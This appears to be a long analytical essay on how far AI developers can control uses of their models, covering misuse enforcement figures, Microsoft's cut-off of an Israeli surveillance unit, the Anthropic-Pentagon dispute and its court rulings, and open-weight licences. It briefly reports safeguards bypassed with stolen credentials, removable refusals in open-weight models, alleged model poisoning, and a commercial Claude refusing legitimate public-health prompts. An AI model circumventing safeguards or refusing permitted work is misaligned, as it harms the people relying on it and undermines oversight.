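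Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child abuse material to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against digital fingerprints of images that investigators already knew, and another 13% came from classifiers that look for new images. Detection works well here because the file itself is forbidden and somebody has usually identified it already. Developers have no similar list of fingerprints for detecting surveillance projects or fraud.

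OpenAI, which counts operations instead of accounts, disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Their activities included scams, hacking, covert political influence and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links one group of accounts to the Russian "Rybar" network. The group wrote and translated posts for a wide set of accounts on X and Telegram that had no open connection to Rybar.

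Outsiders often help find these operations. After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian ring that ran romance and investment scams, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In another case, OpenAI banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups two security firms had already written about (*Cyber Operation*, 2025). At least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

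People who violate use policies sometimes expose themselves through what they ask the model to do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to support an influencer's criticism of the United States. Its operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. More careful operators would have written their own reports, leaving OpenAI with less evidence.

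Google and Microsoft have published fewer figures. In January 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, mostly to work faster at familiar tasks. In a lawsuit made public the same month, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its hosted image generator and then selling the access to others. Stolen credentials make enforcement particularly difficult because the requests appear to come from a trusted customer.

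None of these figures shows what share of misuse developers catch. If a company bans 1,000 scammers, it may have caught 90% of about 1,100 or 1% of 100,000. It cannot tell which without counting the scammers it missed. A rise in bans could mean more abuse or better detection. Outsiders also cannot work out bans as a share of all use, because Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

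One company's records also cover only part of many malicious operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people running them may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban might end an operation or move one stage of it to a rival's model.

In a better test, outsiders would carry out realistic projects that the use policy forbids, without warning the enforcement staff, and publish the percentage the developer caught. This would still miss methods the testers hadn't thought of. Until such results are published, the case reports show that developers can find and stop some serious misuse, but not whether they stop most of it.

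### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The best-documented case of a technology company enforcing its rules against a military customer concerns Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The case involved data storage as well as AI, but Microsoft was in much the same position as a developer that hosts a model, because it owned the computers, its terms forbade the use, and it could switch the service off.

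In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into how the Israeli military used Azure in the war in Gaza. Employees protested, and about a dozen were fired or arrested that year, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

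Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened on the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

On 6 August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The recordings came from mass surveillance, and Microsoft kept them on its own servers in a data centre in the Netherlands. Nine days after the report, Microsoft acknowledged that its standard terms prohibited such a use and opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

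On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Guardian's sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

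Microsoft's view was limited partly by its own promise to customers not to look at their content in an investigation like this. Other customers have good reason to want that promise kept. A hospital would not store patient records with a company that reads them in response to any newspaper accusation. But the promise also kept Microsoft from inspecting the files about the people whose calls the unit recorded, and those people were not Microsoft's customers.

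Microsoft probably had many of the relevant billing records when it cleared the ministry in May, but it seems to have recognised their importance only after journalists described what was being stored and where. This suggests that developers could learn more from ordinary business data than they usually do. An unexplained jump in a spy agency's storage gives the supplier a reason to ask about it, even though it isn't proof of misuse.

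Microsoft's cut-off came seven weeks after the Guardian's article. The unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Guardian extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but there is no sign that the surveillance stopped.

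Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026. The factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, further reviews when circumstances change, and clearer guidance for staff. It had also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

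*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that Microsoft is also re-examining how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Such employees may know what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell their employer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that nobody examined the data itself. None of the new measures would let Microsoft examine such data next time, so it will still depend heavily on staff and journalists to report problems.

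### Why developers rewrote their own rules

Developers can also remove rules. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier, as Klyman notes. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as protecting computer networks, and it was already doing some of this with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

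There is no public sign that any government had demanded the change. Commercial opportunity is the likelier explanation, since OpenAI had found defence work that it wanted and that its old rule appeared to forbid. The company may sincerely have decided that the rule was too broad, because a ban on everything military also covers translating a medical leaflet for soldiers, but it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion just as a new market opened.

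Google's reversal was larger. In 2018 thousands of its employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

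Google's explanation for dropping its weapons pledge combines a belief with a competitive motive, and the two are hard to separate. By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to American defence work in some form, so the pledge was costing Google more business and doing less to limit military use of AI. If no other company could have supplied the Pentagon, Google might still have dropped the pledge, but it would have had much less reason to. Competition therefore seems to explain the decision better than a change in Google's views on weapons. Employees also seem to have had less influence than in 2018, when Google was more afraid of losing them.

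Some changes have tightened the rules. In September 2025, when Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception and on targeting voters, it also added explicit rules against using AI agents to break into computer networks, a form of abuse it had recently seen on its own service. We would expect this addition if OpenAI is right that developers learn from deployment. The explanation that a developer changed its rules because its beliefs changed is most convincing here, because Anthropic had little to gain commercially from the stricter rules.

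Open government pressure came later, with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" order of January 2026. The order applied to every supplier, including those that had already relaxed their public policies. Since then, developers have made their most important concessions to the military in contracts that outsiders can seldom read.

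## When a government buyer rejects the developer's terms

A developer that won't accept a government's terms can decline the work, as Google did in 2018 without lasting penalty. Anthropic tried to keep its own terms in 2026 and lost the government customer.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google's software picked out people and vehicles in the footage. Google gave up the project after its employees objected; about 4,000 signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned.

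The Pentagon let Google withdraw without calling the company a security threat or telling other contractors to avoid it. In 2022, it chose Google as one of four suppliers for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

Project Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone footage with other intelligence to help officers find targets. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google controlled what its own engineers worked on, but its departure had no lasting effect on whether the military used AI to find targets.

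In November 2024 Palantir, which had taken Google's place, began offering Anthropic's Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

### The contract and its two limits

The August 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California is the best account of what followed, because the two sides agreed on most of the facts in it. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer.

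The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it for top secret work. The company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were in force throughout, and nobody at the department recorded them as a security risk.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to remove two of the restrictions.

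Some of the reasons Amodei gave in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, were technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A developer usually knows more than its customer about when its model fails, so the department had reason to take these points seriously. His other argument was that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance. That is a political judgement, on which a company has no special authority. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

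Michael's strongest complaint was that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He said the company's leaders told him this in a meeting on 4 December, and he later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for anything beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer could reasonably object to phoning a company during an operation, even if the company meant the offer as a concession.

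### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

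The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. The government never used the Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to abandon a usage policy. Regulations under the Act let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were among those terms.

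Even a successful order might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. The order could have removed the contractual limits on a model the department already had. But if the model's training made it refuse a task, someone would have had to retrain it, and the people best able to do so worked for Anthropic.

### The sanctions

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

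About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He said no company doing business with the US military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, which rested on two laws.

The government kept negotiating throughout. Michael signed a memorandum on 2 March calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, but on 4 March, the day the company received the formal notice, he emailed Amodei a draft and wrote "I think we are very close here."

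Several agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions, if they lasted, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The disputed Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, much less than the other business under threat.

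### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

The government's case began with the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael gave this warning in his memorandum, and on 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off.

Anthropic's staff replied in sworn statements that the company has no access to a model once it is on the department's systems, and that an installed model doesn't change on its own. The department and its cloud providers test a new version on tasks similar to its intended uses before approving it. The government offered no evidence against any of this, so Lin's finding that the two limits were purely contractual rests on undisputed facts.

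Michael dropped his warning from his next declaration, a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued that Anthropic might instead secretly "poison" a future version.

Anthropic is known to have asked about a particular use only once, when one of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to press accounts in the court file, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, though he named no step that the company took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. A developer that can learn about uses only by asking will probably ask less often if its customer treats questions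 as a sign of disloyalty.

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin, who sits in San Francisco, had blocked the sanctions temporarily in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Hegseth had based one of his designations on a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." She reasoned that a supplier doesn't become a potential enemy of the United States by insisting on a contract term.

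She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required. He had to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that he did. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

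Lin's broadest finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, which violates the First Amendment. The government replied that it had imposed the sanctions because Anthropic refused to change the contract, not because of its criticism. Lin pointed out that the department had accepted the limits for two years and raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. In his memorandum, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also argued that Anthropic could poison a model whatever its contract said. By that argument, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

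The judge rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had based his other designation on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that law, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there.

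In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

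At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her colleagues were more worried about the technology. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

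On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Henderson dissenting. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority read these words broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took *manipulate* to mean arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and *deny* to mean decline to grant or allow. On this reading, a supplier with good motives can still be a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but ruled that they didn't matter.

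The majority ruled against Anthropic even though it had no access to installed models, relying on the company's influence over future versions. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

Henderson argued that *manipulate* takes its meaning from the words around it. Since it is listed with sabotage and malicious functions, she thought it covered only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She argued that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, though the Clearinghouse's summary reports the opposite.

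The wording partly supports the majority, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "adversary". But Henderson's reading better explains why the list mentions malice. If *manipulate* covers any control over how a product works, nearly every software company manipulates its product, and the narrower words before it add very little.

She also wrote in her dissent that, as a result of the ruling, whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits, so other suppliers without one may face the same choice.

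### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different laws to different designations. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the older law, which has a narrower definition. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still prevents the agencies she named from enforcing Trump's ban, and Hegseth can't bar defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

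The courts' constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the speech was protected but found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The courts may have differed partly because Lin also considered Trump's and Hegseth's angry public posts and their much wider bans. But both designations came from the same dispute and drew on the same memorandum by Michael.

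Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the company's answer before acting. The D.C. Circuit thought urgency justified doing both afterwards. It also thought Anthropic could no longer show harm from the delay, because Hegseth had since considered and rejected its objections.

Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

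In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lin's August ruling has probably made that appeal moot, since a final judgment normally replaces a temporary order. The government would then need to appeal the final judgment to get her findings reversed.

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, without waiting for the courts. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, a court is unlikely to make the Pentagon resume using its technology.

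### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its "all lawful purposes" agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions. The published text bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction would therefore cover less if the department relaxed its policy and no law or regulation required human control. OpenAI says that unpublished terms would still hold the department to its old policy.

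In early March, after the backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment that banned intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also banned tracking them "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which would include purchased location records. OpenAI said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its models under this contract without a further modification.

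The wording of the amended surveillance clause is fairly close to the limit Anthropic had wanted. It would cover the protest-tracking project if the tracking was deliberate and the people tracked were Americans. OpenAI may also be better placed to enforce it, because it runs its models in its own cloud and says its cleared staff will stay involved. But Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked.

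The US government has since put OpenAI's technical control in doubt. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval. If updating a safety filter counts as modifying the model, a developer would need its customer's permission to start blocking a new kind of misuse. A developer that hosts the model would still see more than Anthropic could on a closed network, but its power to stop a use would depend partly on the customer.

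Google reached a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April. The company hasn't published the text, but according to press reports the Pentagon may use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported wording, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google could cite the surveillance clause in a complaint, but if the government insisted the surveillance was lawful, the company would have little basis for objecting.

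xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems in February, before the deadline Hegseth gave Anthropic. It has published no contractual limits, so outsiders can't tell whether it has any.

| Developer | Uses allowed | Main limits | What the developer can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the sanctions | Most national security work, including offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | It could object, leave or withhold new models |
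| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and no independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | It may be able to block uses in its cloud, though the June memorandum could restrict this |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight | It can object, but it has no veto and must help adjust its filters |
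| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | None published | Unknown |

OpenAI's amendment is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top. Anthropic's refusal made domestic surveillance a public issue, and OpenAI then asked for and got stronger wording on it. But OpenAI had already accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic was resisting, which made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. Google's agreement, signed several weeks after OpenAI's amendment, reportedly has weaker terms.

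### A standard clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. It would have required suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and barred those systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

The draft went further than the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic in that Anthropic could negotiate over its contract for months, while a small firm generally has to accept GSA's standard terms to sell through its catalogue. Many of those firms resell another company's model, so they would have had to promise rights that only the developer could grant.

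The ban on refusals would also have affected built-in safeguards, which give developers some control in practice because civilian agencies often use the same hosted products as businesses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that it had acted in bad faith. A public health agency might want a rule against refusals after such an experience, but a rule broad enough to prevent these mistakes could also remove safeguards against real misuse.

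GSA backed away from the licence in June, and the final clause took effect on 19 October. The effect of a supplier's usage policy under such a clause depends on which document takes precedence when they conflict. GSA's standard commercial terms generally rank a supplier's licence below the government's clauses. A usage policy can therefore bind an agency where it doesn't conflict with those clauses, but it can't take away a right they grant.

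European developers have no obvious legal advantage here. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company that refused a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

### Buying elsewhere and punishing the supplier

Lin and the D.C. Circuit both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. It can refuse Anthropic's terms, let the agreement lapse and give the work to OpenAI, as it gave Google's work to Palantir. The argument from democratic authority supports all of these choices.

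Many people who accept that argument still opposed the sanctions. Rozenshtein, who wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. So did retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. A company that loses one sale can still decide whether to accept the terms of the next. But if it also risks losing its other customers, the government can influence what the company says and sells elsewhere.

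The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the distinction between changing suppliers and punishing one less clear, because it allows the government to exclude a company from other contractors' military work for insisting on a term. The exclusion is narrower than Hegseth's original ban, but it reaches well beyond the contract in dispute. If the ruling survives, a developer negotiating with the Pentagon will have to consider the risk of exclusion before it asks for any limit on use.

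### How much control Anthropic lost

Anthropic could no longer keep both its two limits and its customer after this dispute. It already had no technical control over its models on the Pentagon's network. The department had accepted the limits in 2024, when few other advanced models were available for classified work. It demanded their removal as more suppliers became available, and Hegseth mentioned those suppliers in the February meeting. Competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's position a good deal.

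Politics mattered too, since nothing about the technology required the government to threaten Anthropic's other business. The "any lawful use" order of January 2026 was a new policy, and another administration might have kept the old terms or let the contract end quietly, as the Pentagon did with Google.

Anthropic might not have kept its terms even if it had no rivals. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act as well as to drop the company, and the Act is most useful to a government that can't get what it wants elsewhere. With no alternative to Claude, the Pentagon would have had more reason to use the Act. A developer with no rivals is less likely to lose a government customer, but the government may force it to keep supplying the technology.

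## What control remains once weights are public or rivals catch up

The Pentagon could part with Anthropic because other companies were ready to supply it. Users without a government's budget can also get around a developer's refusal, either by downloading a model with published weights or by waiting until another developer catches up.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or withdraw the copies. If someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it only in the next version. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, describes these losses as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

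Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, though they sometimes don't need to. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, the models' safeguards rarely interfered. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software.

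Many users want open weights because the developer can't interfere. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and nobody can change or discontinue the copy it relies on. The US order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every customer, made open weights more attractive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A foreign firm that had just lost Fable 5 could download a weaker model that no government order could switch off.

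Open weights can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that criminals can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

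### What a licence can still do

Once the weights are public, the developer's main remaining tool is the licence. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's study, 12 had published the weights of their main models. Their policies banned 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers that kept their weights closed. Klyman suggests this may be partly because a developer that can't enforce a ban against individual users gives up little by adding it.

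Ordinary software licences get much of their legal force from copyright. Copying a program requires the owner's permission, the owner can attach conditions, and anyone who breaks certain conditions can be sued for infringement. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that this works for AI models. American copyright law requires a human author, and a computer calculates a model's weights during training. Even if a court treated the developer's staff as authors, it might see the weights as a functional object, which copyright doesn't protect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no precedent has settled this, so a developer that sued for infringement would first have to convince the court that copyright covers the weights.

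Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which generally binds only people who accepted its terms. Someone who gets a modified copy from another website may never have accepted them. Klyman notes that many licences with use restrictions also don't require the people who accept them to enforce the restrictions on anyone they pass the model to, and that the developer may be unable to sue those later users itself.

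A licence still influences people who want to stay within the law. Klyman expects most companies to comply because they fear being sued, and most individuals don't want to do anything it forbids. An insurer's lawyers might therefore stop a project that the licence rules out. But a licence is unlikely to deter someone who buys location records to track protesters in secret, because the developer has no way to check whether they comply.

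Developers also use licences to protect themselves. Meta's licences for its Llama models require users to cover Meta's costs from any claim over their use of the model. This protection gives a company a reason to write restrictions even if it never expects to enforce them.

### Terms that get lost on the way

People usually train an open-weight model further, compress it, combine it with others or build it into apps, and the original licence terms often disappear along the way. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become looser as people adapt each other's work. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, bans certain uses, including making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include the licence. Many people replaced it with a more permissive one anyway, and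 did the same with Meta's Llama licences.

Licence terms are lost more often when programmers build models into applications. According to *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), only 0.4% of applications kept a licence written specially for machine learning, the category most likely to restrict use. About 92% kept a permissive licence, which imposes few conditions, and 25% kept a "copyleft" licence, which requires any adapted version to carry the same licence. Programmers may respect copyleft more often than machine-learning licences because they have worked with it for decades.

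Even a careful company can be misled about a licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training data through models to applications. Of these, 91,067 began with no known licence but had a definite one further along. The study warns that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises owners who need compliance to add contracts or control who can download.

When an app drops a model's licence terms, the next person to build on that app won't learn that the restrictions exist, so the licence can't deter them from misusing the model. A lost licence isn't itself evidence of misuse. A recipe app that drops Gemma's terms, for example, probably never does anything they forbid.

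### Who enforces model licences

The few known cases of enforcement mostly involve the websites that host models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes a rare case in which Hugging Face removed models and cited the licence. In 2023, somebody leaked the first Llama model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing website GitHub, which took down a program that downloaded the leaked files. GitHub did this without a court deciding whether Meta had a copyright in the weights.

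The leaked Llama files kept circulating through file-sharing networks. Hosting sites also oversee thousands of models, each of which may have its own restrictions, and Klyman reports that the sites struggle to enforce even their own policies.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 under a policy that banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers in China, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. They had trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence and operational decisions. A paper by researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare.

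Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and violated its policy. Meta had no account to close and no practical way to make the researchers stop, and it learned of the work only because they had published it. The harm may have been small, since the model was old, the training set was modest, and there was no public evidence that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

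Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It later extended the offer to allied governments. Meta said the success of American open models was in the interest of America and its allies. Meta had probably begun planning this before the report, even though the timing suggests a reaction to it, because it named more than a dozen partners and that would have been hard to arrange in three days.

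Meta's ban probably affected American contractors much more than the Chinese army. Lockheed Martin has lawyers and government customers who would notice a breach, so it had good reason to wait for permission. The Chinese researchers could use the model without Meta's permission and had little to fear from breaking its rules. A licence like this can therefore keep a model from the armies its developer is most willing to supply while doing little to stop their rivals from using it.

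### Release terms since then

Meta has since released a leading model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the April 2026 model as available only through a hosted service.

Other developers publish their weights without trying to restrict use. Epoch AI classes several of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, as unrestricted. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, and released it under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that Apache 2.0, another common permissive licence, grants such broad rights that there is no legal room to add limits on use. A developer that chooses these terms gives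 up both its right to object to a use and its power to stop it.

Some developers still restrict how their models can be used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models whose licences include usage policies made up a growing share of downloads on Hugging Face. But these restrictions matter less when anyone who wants a capable model without them has several to choose from.

### Choices that have to come before release

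A developer that plans to publish weights has to make its most important decisions about use beforehand. It can, for example, try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched a large training set for suspicious terms, had a classifier judge the documents that contained them, and removed those it flagged as being about dangerous biology. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

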